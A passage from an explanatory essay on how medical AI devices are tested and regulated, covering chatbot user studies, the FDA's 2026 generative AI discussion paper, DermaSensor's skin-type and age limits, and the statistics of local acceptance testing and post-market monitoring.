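A company can also restrict what the language model does. The FDA cleared UpDoc through the 510(k) route in December 2025, and Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes it as a conversational interface around a fixed protocol. A company can test a fixed protocol much more thoroughly than free conversation. But if the language model misunderstands a patient's account, the device will apply the protocol to the wrong facts, even if the protocol itself is correct.

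### The same model with and without its users

Bean and colleagues (2026) measured how much accuracy a chatbot can lose when ordinary people use it. They gave 1,298 participants written medical scenarios from a set of ten and asked what condition the person described might have and what that person should do. Some participants consulted one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used whatever resources they normally would.

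When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. Participants using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which Mukundan and colleagues note was worse than the control group. The models alone identified the right course of action in 56.3% of cases. Participants using them did so in fewer than 44.2%, which was not significantly different from the control group.

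Some participants left out important details, and the models misinterpreted some messages. Participants also didn't consistently follow good advice. A benchmark that supplies every relevant fact and scores the model's answer would catch only the misinterpretations. Simulated patients didn't predict the failures either, so a company that replaces human participants with software may miss them.

The participants were acting out scenarios, so they may have paid less attention than people who were ill, and they couldn't examine themselves to check a symptom. All three models date from 2024. Newer models may ask better questions, but a company would have to test this with users, since the older models also identified conditions very well when tested without them.

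Wording alone can change a language model's advice. In *The Medium is the Message* (2025), Gourabathina and colleagues altered patients' messages without changing the clinical facts, for example by adding typing errors and extra spaces or by making the language more hesitant or dramatic. Across nine kinds of change, four language models became 7% to 9% more likely to advise patients to manage their condition at home, and their clinical accuracy fell. Patients who are anxious or write with difficulty might therefore receive worse advice for the same illness. The altered messages only imitate such patients, so these figures may not match the effect in real communities.

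### The FDA's discussion paper

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. It covers devices that use generative AI, meaning models that produce new content such as text or images. The paper is neither guidance nor policy. The FDA states that the paper doesn't set out even proposed expectations for the evidence in future applications, and that it leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) says formal policy could be months or years away.

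The FDA acknowledges that testing a representative sample may be impractical for generative AI devices because "the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large" (quoted in Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). It is instead considering a two-stage assessment of competency, with benchmarking (laboratory tests on reusable sets of cases) followed by clinical confirmation.

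Both stages would evaluate the device as patients or doctors will use it, not just the underlying language model. Two companies can build on the same model but give it different instructions, reference material and safety filters, so a good score for the model, or for another company's chatbot, would not be enough.

A company would choose from ten benchmark elements according to the device's intended use and risk. According to Innolitics, a consultancy that sells help with such applications, they are:

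| Group | Element | What the tests might examine |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising emergencies | Whether the device escalates too late or too readily |
| Safety | Staying within scope | Attempts to manipulate it, and needless refusals |
| Safety | Uncertainty and deferral | False confidence about disputed or outdated facts |
| Clinical proficiency | Clinical knowledge | Current guidelines and drug interactions |
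| Clinical proficiency | Gathering information | Follow-up questions and hasty conclusions |
| Clinical proficiency | Calculation | Doses, unit conversions and implausible values |
| Clinical proficiency | Communication | Health literacy, empathy and coercive language |
| Generalisability | Robustness | Paraphrases, repeated runs and long conversations |
| Generalisability | Subgroup performance | Demographics, dialects, accents and literacy |
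| Agentic conduct | Acting through other software | Tool errors, and human approval before irreversible steps |

The two generalisability elements come closest to testing a change of population. To test robustness, a company could word each case in ten ways and count how often the advice changes. This would measure consistency, but a chatbot can give the same wrong advice all ten times, so the company should also report accuracy.

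To define subgroups, the company could combine four dialects with three levels of literacy, making 12 groups. At 139 cases per group, from the earlier sample-size formula, it would need 1,668 emergency cases to estimate sensitivity for emergencies in every group. This is more feasible than it would be for X-rays, because the company can script emergencies instead of waiting for them. However, someone has to write the messages. The FDA invites the use of synthetic data and "virtual patient avatars", but an avatar's dialect will be realistic only if the software imitates it well.

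The FDA also suggests setting methods and pass marks in advance and using judges, whether human or language model, that are independent of both the company and the model's developer. It notes that public benchmarks may be unrepresentative or too easy for current models, and that their questions may already be in a model's training data.

Clinical confirmation could take five forms, in increasing order of rigour:

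1. The company runs the device on stored inputs from real patients.
2. In a shadow deployment, the device receives live inputs, but its outputs don't affect care.
3. Trained actors play patients and converse with the device.
4. Clinicians judge its outputs on real cases.
5. A prospective study, sometimes a randomised trial, follows its use in practice.

The FDA might not require a prospective study for every device. Stored inputs or a shadow deployment could be very informative about a device that summarises records, but they are much weaker tests of a chatbot. In a stored conversation, the patient is replying to someone other than the chatbot, and in a shadow deployment, the patient never sees the chatbot's replies. Neither can reveal the failures that Bean and colleagues found. Actors can respond to the chatbot, but an actor who has learned a script may mention symptoms that a real patient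 would omit.

The amount of evidence required would depend on how independently the device acts and how serious a wrong output could be. Advice about hydrocortisone for poison ivy would require less evidence than advice on whether chest pain needs emergency care. The FDA hasn't settled how many patients each study needs. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, a law firm's commentary, Lenz (2026) adds that the FDA's paper doesn't explain how a company should derive pass marks for a device whose outputs vary. The FDA also asks whether monitoring after sale could justify accepting more uncertainty beforehand.

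### Examining a device like a doctor

The FDA says the approach is inspired "at a high level" by how clinicians are evaluated and credentialed. An exam can't cover every patient a doctor might see, so it samples some knowledge and skills, and supervised practice tests others. The FDA reasons that a device with open-ended inputs needs similar evaluation.

The weak point is the inference from tested cases to untested ones. A doctor who answers a written question about kidney failure has normally learned the answer through years in classrooms and on wards. That training also taught the doctor to ask about urine output, notice confusion and understand a vague reply, so the exam provides evidence about skills it doesn't test directly. Examiners also know from long experience what people who passed went on to do.

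A language model can learn to answer medical exam questions without learning to gather information from patients. *Performance Assessment Strategies for Generative AI Applications in Healthcare* (2025) describes MedQA, a prominent benchmark of multiple-choice questions derived from the US medical licensing exam. Each question contains the facts needed to answer it, so a high score is little evidence that a model would have obtained those facts from a patient. Mukundan and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Hager and colleagues that found limitations in how the tested models gathered information and made treatment decisions. A model may also have seen the exam questions during training, and success on an old version of the exam may not carry over to the next.

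Examining a doctor is a useful but inexact analogy for testing a medical chatbot. A company can test a chatbot on 10,000 conversations overnight, which no examiner could ask of a doctor, and can repeat the test after every change. Testing more situations directly leaves less to infer. But the company still has to show that, for that kind of device, scores on its benchmark predict performance with real users. Clinical confirmation could provide this evidence if the company compared benchmark and clinical results across several devices or versions.

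### Responses on the docket

The FDA accepted comments until 19 October under docket FDA-2026-N-7874. It received more than 500, with widely varying advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports rigorous evaluation and calls the two-part view of risk "a meaningful conceptual advance". Its main objection to the testing proposal is to the idea of general competency. It wants companies to test the specific tasks a device will perform, such as gathering relevant information or recognising when a patient needs urgent care, and to report where the device is unreliable. This would avoid suggesting that the device has a doctor's general competence.

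The Chamber's proposal would make claims narrower and easier to check, but it wouldn't by itself show that a device works for unfamiliar users. "Recognises when a patient needs urgent care" is a specific task, yet it covers every way a patient might describe a heart attack. The company would also have to name the languages and kinds of user it tested.

The Chamber also asks for examples of when a shadow deployment would provide reliable enough evidence. It warns that companies may rate similar devices differently unless the FDA sets clear criteria for risk. It also warns that sharp boundaries between risk levels could encourage companies to design around the categories. It opposes treating a device as riskier simply because patients use it. The FDA is considering this because patients can't easily check the output. Bean and colleagues' results support some extra caution.

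Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing healthcare providers want developers to be responsible for the safety and performance of these devices. The groups argue that developers are best equipped to evaluate the devices. This is probably true of the model, which a clinic can't inspect or test at scale. But the clinic knows better than the developer which languages its patients speak and what they tend to leave out, so the developer would need the clinic's help to write a realistic test.

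## Local tests and limits on use

A company that can't show that its device works for every patient in the indication can ask for a narrower indication. Hospitals can test the device on their own patients before relying on it, and a regulator can authorise it on condition that the company keeps measuring its accuracy. The FDA authorised DermaSensor, a skin-cancer device, for a narrower indication and required the company to keep measuring its accuracy.

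### Narrowing the claim

A device's label can exclude a group of patients from the indication, or include them with a warning that the evidence for them is limited. American doctors may legally use a device outside its indication, so neither the exclusion nor the warning binds them.

An input check is stricter, because the software withholds its result when a patient falls outside the limits. It might require the user to enter the patient's age, or read the make of scanner from the image file. These simple checks are more dependable than a detector of unfamiliar images, but they work only for traits the software can obtain. A limit on the label must also be one the doctor can apply. "Not for small pneumothoraces" would be useless, because the doctor can't know the size of a pneumothorax before finding it.

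Abstaining also has a drawback, since staff must read the declined X-rays unaided. A device that declines 5% of X-rays at the test hospitals might decline 30% at a clinic with old equipment. But the clinic can measure its own rate within days, without any confirmed diagnoses, and decide whether the device is still worth buying.

### DermaSensor's limits and the evidence for them

DermaSensor is a handheld device that shines light into a mole or other skin lesion. A model analyses the light that scatters back, and the device displays "Monitor" or "Investigate Further". The FDA authorised it through the De Novo route in January 2024, for doctors who aren't dermatologists. They may use it on lesions they already suspect of being melanoma, basal cell carcinoma or squamous cell carcinoma, to help decide whether to refer the patient to a dermatologist.

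The FDA's decision summary, which Innolitics reproduces, describes a main study of 1,005 patients at 22 sites in the United States and Australia. Doctors biopsied all 1,579 lesions. The device flagged 214 of the 224 high-risk lesions (cancers and severely atypical moles), a sensitivity of 95.5%, but its specificity was only 20.7%. The study included 976 white patients and seven Black patients. Fitzpatrick skin types V and VI, the two darkest, accounted for 128 patients in the study but only 11 of the 1,067 training records, although skin type was unknown for about a third of those records.

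The limits on use follow the gaps in this evidence:

| Limit | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Only patients aged 40 or over | The device flagged five of seven melanomas in younger patients |
| Warning for skin types IV to VI | 12 melanomas in the main study |
| Not for palms, soles or under the nails | No tests |
| Warning for patients at increased risk, such as those with weakened immunity | No specific evaluation |

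(The melanoma counts here and below include severely atypical moles.)

The age limit also affected whether the device met a sensitivity target. The special controls for this type of device require a sensitivity of at least 90% for the lesions most likely to spread, unless the company gives a clinical reason for accepting less. In patients of all ages, the device flagged 42 of 48 melanomas, or 87.5%. In those aged 40 or over, it flagged 37 of 41, or 90.2%, with a confidence interval from 76.9% to 97.3%. Excluding younger patients protects them from a device that may work badly for them. But the study enrolled adults from the age of 22, which suggests that someone chose the limit after seeing the results, and choosing a limit that way tends to make a device look better than it is.

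For skin types IV to VI, the device flagged 10 of the 12 melanomas, and primary care doctors without it identified 8. The FDA considers this "suggestive of a margin of safety". But with only 12 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the device's sensitivity is about 52% to 98%.

In a separate study, 77 doctors judged photographs of lesions before and after seeing the device's result. Their sensitivity for melanoma rose from 68.8% to 75.4% overall, but for skin type IV it fell from 72.7% to 57.8%. There were only two type IV melanomas, so a single misleading result could explain the fall. The summary's table still doesn't support its conclusion that the device improved doctors' performance across types I to VI, because it shows a decline for type IV and includes no type VI melanomas.

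The label advises doctors to base decisions about pigmented lesions in patients with skin types IV to VI mainly on their own clinical concern. This is close to telling doctors not to rely on the device for these patients, even though the indication still includes them. The exclusion of palms, soles and nails also affects these patients, because melanoma in people with dark skin occurs disproportionately there.

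### What has happened since DermaSensor's authorisation

The FDA also required a post-market study. According to Innolitics' copy of the summary, the study should over-represent skin types IV to VI and be large enough to confirm that the device is no less accurate than it was before authorisation. The company must then update the label with the results. Venkatesh, Kadakia and Gilbert (2024), in *Learnings from the first AI-enabled skin cancer device for primary care*, approve of this focus on under-represented patients but would prefer such evidence before authorisation. They add that only 5% of the doctors in the main study were rural, although rural patients wait longest for a dermatologist.

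DermaSensor has registered a post-market study of 396 patients with lesions that might be melanoma, at two sites. The entry criteria don't mention skin type, though the sites could still recruit to a quota. In the main study, about 3.6% of the lesions counted in the melanoma results for skin types IV to VI were melanomas. At that rate, the new study would include only about 14 melanomas even if all 396 patients had those skin types and one lesion each. If the device flagged all 14, the lower confidence limit for its sensitivity would be 77%. With the main study's mix of skin types, the new study would include about five melanomas in types IV to VI.

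The study began in October 2024, and DermaSensor expects to finish the main data collection in April 2027, more than three years after authorisation. DermaSensor (2024) updated the registry entry later that month, so it may no longer match the company's plans.

The company has also published an analysis of the device's sensitivity by skin type, but MassDevice reports that it reused data from the main study. *Prospective evaluation of an AI-enabled elastic scattering spectroscopy device for triage* (Jaklitsch, Chang and colleagues, 2025) covers 150 new patients who came to three dermatology offices with a lesion they had noticed themselves. The device flagged all 22 cancers but also 116 of the 128 other lesions, so its specificity was 9.4%, less than half the figure in the main study. Its AUC was 0.79 in both studies. As with the edema classifier at Stanford, the device ranked cases as well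 as before, but its threshold didn't suit the new patients, this time producing too many flags instead of too few.

That study included patients under 40 and lesions that no primary care doctor had assessed, so it mostly tested the device outside its indication. It didn't report skin type, and only three of the cancers were melanomas. In June 2026, DermaSensor (2026) announced a new European CE mark and a collaboration with Britain's National Health Service, so the device is reaching new populations before the American study is due to finish.

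### An acceptance test at one hospital

A hospital can start with a shadow deployment, also called silent running. Within a few days, staff can check whether the images arrive intact, how often the device abstains and what share of patients it flags. Measuring accuracy takes longer because it requires confirmed diagnoses.

Suppose the hospital wants to show that a device's sensitivity is above 0.80, and the company's own tests suggest that it is 0.90. The number of patients with the disease that the hospital needs is:

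n = [1.645 × √(0.80 × 0.20) + 0.842 × √(0.90 × 0.10)]² ÷ (0.90 − 0.80)² ≈ 83

The 1.645 sets the chance of accepting a device whose sensitivity is only 0.80 at 5%. The 0.842 gives a device whose sensitivity really is 0.90 an 80% chance of passing. The test then works like this:

1. Before starting, the hospital fixes the threshold, the reference standard and the pass mark.
2. It runs the device silently on patients as they arrive, until 83 of them have the disease. At 5% prevalence, that takes about 1,660 patients.
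3. It confirms the diagnosis in every patient, including those the device didn't flag.
4. It accepts the device if at least 73 of the 83 sick patients were flagged.

A hospital that takes 100 relevant X-rays a week would finish the test in about four months, but a clinic that takes ten would need more than three years. The test is also so strict that a device with a sensitivity of 0.85, which is above the minimum, would pass only about 28% of the time.

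Testing on stored X-rays is faster, since a hospital can search its archive for 83 patients with a confirmed diagnosis. But this search finds only the cases that doctors diagnosed, and a device may do worse on the ones they missed.

A small clinic can still test for gross failure. It could collect 20 positive cases, which takes about 400 patients at 5% prevalence, and reject the device if it flags 15 or fewer. This rule would reject a device with 0.60 sensitivity about 95% of the time, and one with 0.90 sensitivity only about 4% of the time. It would easily have caught the edema classifier's collapse at Stanford. But it would accept a device with 0.80 sensitivity about 63% of the time, so passing is weak evidence that the device works well.

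### Whether every hospital should keep testing

Youssef and colleagues argued in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* (2023) that each hospital should test a model before using it and at regular intervals afterwards. Good results elsewhere don't establish that a model will work at a new hospital, and its performance there may decline as patients, equipment and clinical practice change. Van Calster and colleagues reached a similar view the same year, and the wide prediction intervals for new sites support this view.

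Local tests are easier to justify as an addition to external tests than as a replacement for them. A company that tests its device at ten outside hospitals can discover a serious fault before anyone buys the device. Without those tests, hundreds of hospitals might each have to discover the same fault separately.

Many hospitals also lack the staff to run local tests. Nong and colleagues reported in 2025 that about 61% of American hospitals using predictive models had evaluated their accuracy on local data. The hospitals reported this themselves in a survey, and an evaluation could be far less thorough than the 83-case test. If only well-funded hospitals can test properly, patients elsewhere get either an untested device or none.

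A device whose performance has not changed can still fail a repeat test. If its sensitivity stays at 0.90 and a hospital repeats the 83-case test every year, the device has only about a one-in-three chance of passing five times in a row. After the first test, it makes more sense to look for evidence of a decline than to require the device to pass again every year.

Local testing also moves responsibility from the manufacturer to the hospital. After a missed diagnosis, a manufacturer could argue that the hospital chose to use the device based on its own test. Sharing the work does have a precedent in federal rules, which require American clinical laboratories to verify the performance of an FDA-cleared test, such as a blood test, before they report patients' results. A laboratory can buy blood samples with known values to do this, but a hospital can't buy X-rays of its own patients. The manufacturer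 could still supply the test's software and statistical plan and pay for the confirming scans.

### Assurance laboratories

Small hospitals could also share the work. *A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories*, by Shah and colleagues (JAMA, 2023), proposed laboratories that would test models on data from many patients and publish the results, including those for subgroups. The Coalition for Health AI, whose members include hospitals and technology companies, took up the idea.

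Opponents mainly worried about who would run the laboratories. In 2024 several Republican members of Congress objected that large technology companies and academic hospitals would judge products that compete with their own. Rules on conflicts of interest could reduce that problem.

A harder problem is that a laboratory's patients differ from the hospital's, so its certificate, like any external validation, may not hold there. A laboratory with data from 50 hospitals could reweight its results to match a particular clinic's mix of ages and scanners, which would help if the differences that matter are in the records. Reweighting couldn't reveal that the clinic stores its images differently or that its patients come in with milder disease.

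The laboratories' tests haven't become a requirement for selling AI devices. The FDA's draft guidance on these devices doesn't require them, and federal health officials distanced themselves from the coalition in 2025. That September, the coalition and the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, recommended in voluntary guidance that hospitals monitor the AI tools they use. This returns much of the work to the hospitals that the laboratories were meant to help.

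### Planning changes in advance

A company that discovers its device works badly for some patients may want to retrain the model, but a significant change to a cleared device normally needs a new FDA application. Under the FDA's August 2025 guidance, the company can ask for permission in advance by submitting a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the intended changes, sets out a protocol for making and testing them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the protocol.

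A skin-cancer company might plan to retrain its model once it has 200 new melanomas from patients with dark skin. The protocol could allow the update only if the lower confidence limit for sensitivity in a separate test group of such patients is above 80% and accuracy in other patients doesn't fall. This would get an improvement to patients sooner, but the protocol wouldn't oblige the company to collect the 200 melanomas.

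The guidance also allows changes that differ between sites, so a company could adapt its model to one hospital's scanners. Each version would then have less evidence behind it than a single version used everywhere. Any update makes a hospital's acceptance test less informative, because the hospital tested the old version. A sensible hospital would keep its 83 positive cases and run every new version on them, provided the company never uses those cases for training.

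### Trading evidence before sale for monitoring afterwards

In its discussion paper on generative AI, the FDA raised the idea of accepting more uncertainty before sale in exchange for monitoring afterwards. Covington reads this as a sign that the agency may be open to leaving some assurance work until after sale. In an earlier request for comments, described by the law firm Crowell & Moring, the FDA asked how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use and what should trigger a reassessment.

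The FDA has already made this trade for some skin-cancer devices. Its *Reclassification of Optical Diagnostic Devices for Melanoma Detection and Electrical Impedance Spectrometers* (March 2026) moved two older devices for dermatologists, MelaFind and Nevisense, from class III to class II, so new devices of this type can now use the 510(k) route instead of PMA. In 2022, most of the FDA's outside advisers said they didn't have enough information to set special controls. The FDA disagreed, but it added a requirement for accuracy data from real use, which it can waive if the evidence gathered before sale is good enough. Labels must also identify groups for whom the company hasn't validated the device.

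The best argument for the trade is that some evidence is very hard to get before sale. Melanoma is rare in people with dark skin, so a company might need many years and hundreds of clinics to find 83 cases. Routine use in thousands of clinics could find them sooner, and it would include the ordinary doctors and patients whom trials tend to miss. Meanwhile, other patients would have a device that may help them.

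The argument against selling a device while evidence is still being collected is that the patients it has been tested on least bear the risk in the meantime. The company also has less reason to hurry once it can sell the device. At the 2022 meeting, the FDA's advisers accepted that some studies might have to go ahead without every skin type, but they worried that companies would lose the motivation to collect data on darker skin later. DermaSensor's small, slow study makes that worry look reasonable. Kayla Cristales, a lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive, expects the FDA to rely heavily on companies themselves for updates about generative AI devices.

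Authorising a device for an under-studied group in exchange for later evidence would be safer if the authorisation lapsed when the company failed to produce that evidence by a fixed date. The company would then lose sales if it missed the deadline, and patients would know how long the uncertainty could last.

### How long monitoring takes to notice a drop

Suppose a device's sensitivity falls from 0.90 to 0.80 at one hospital. To have an 80% chance of detecting the fall, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the hospital needs about 69 patients with the disease. If it sees ten a month, collecting them takes about seven months. If each diagnosis takes another three months to confirm, ten months pass before the hospital can act, and by then the device has missed about ten more patients than it would have at its old sensitivity. A clinic that sees two such patients a month would need just over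 three years, including the time to confirm diagnoses.

Pooling data from 100 hospitals would provide 69 cases within days, but it could hide a local failure. If sensitivity falls by ten points at one of 100 equally sized hospitals, the average falls by only a tenth of a point.

Late diagnoses can also make a failing device look good. Doctors investigate flagged patients quickly, while a missed patient may return only when the disease has progressed. Out of 100 sick patients, a device with a sensitivity of 80% flags 80 and misses 20. If only five of those 20 have a diagnosis by the end of the year, the records contain 85 sick patients, 80 of whom the device flagged. Its sensitivity appears to be 94%, higher than its true value before the fall. A hospital that knew its earlier records had the same fault could still look for a decline, from an apparent 97% to 94%, but would need about 214 known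 cases instead of 69.

Monitoring can work well overall but still provide too little data on under-represented patients. *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* covers DERM, another skin-cancer product, at two British sites. The data included more than 1,100 skin cancers, and DERM's sensitivity for cancer was between 96% and 100%. But only 159 lesions came from patients with skin types V and VI, and only 94 of those had a final diagnosis. Those 94 included one basal cell carcinoma and one very early squamous cell cancer. DERM referred both correctly, but two cases are too few to estimate its sensitivity in these patients.
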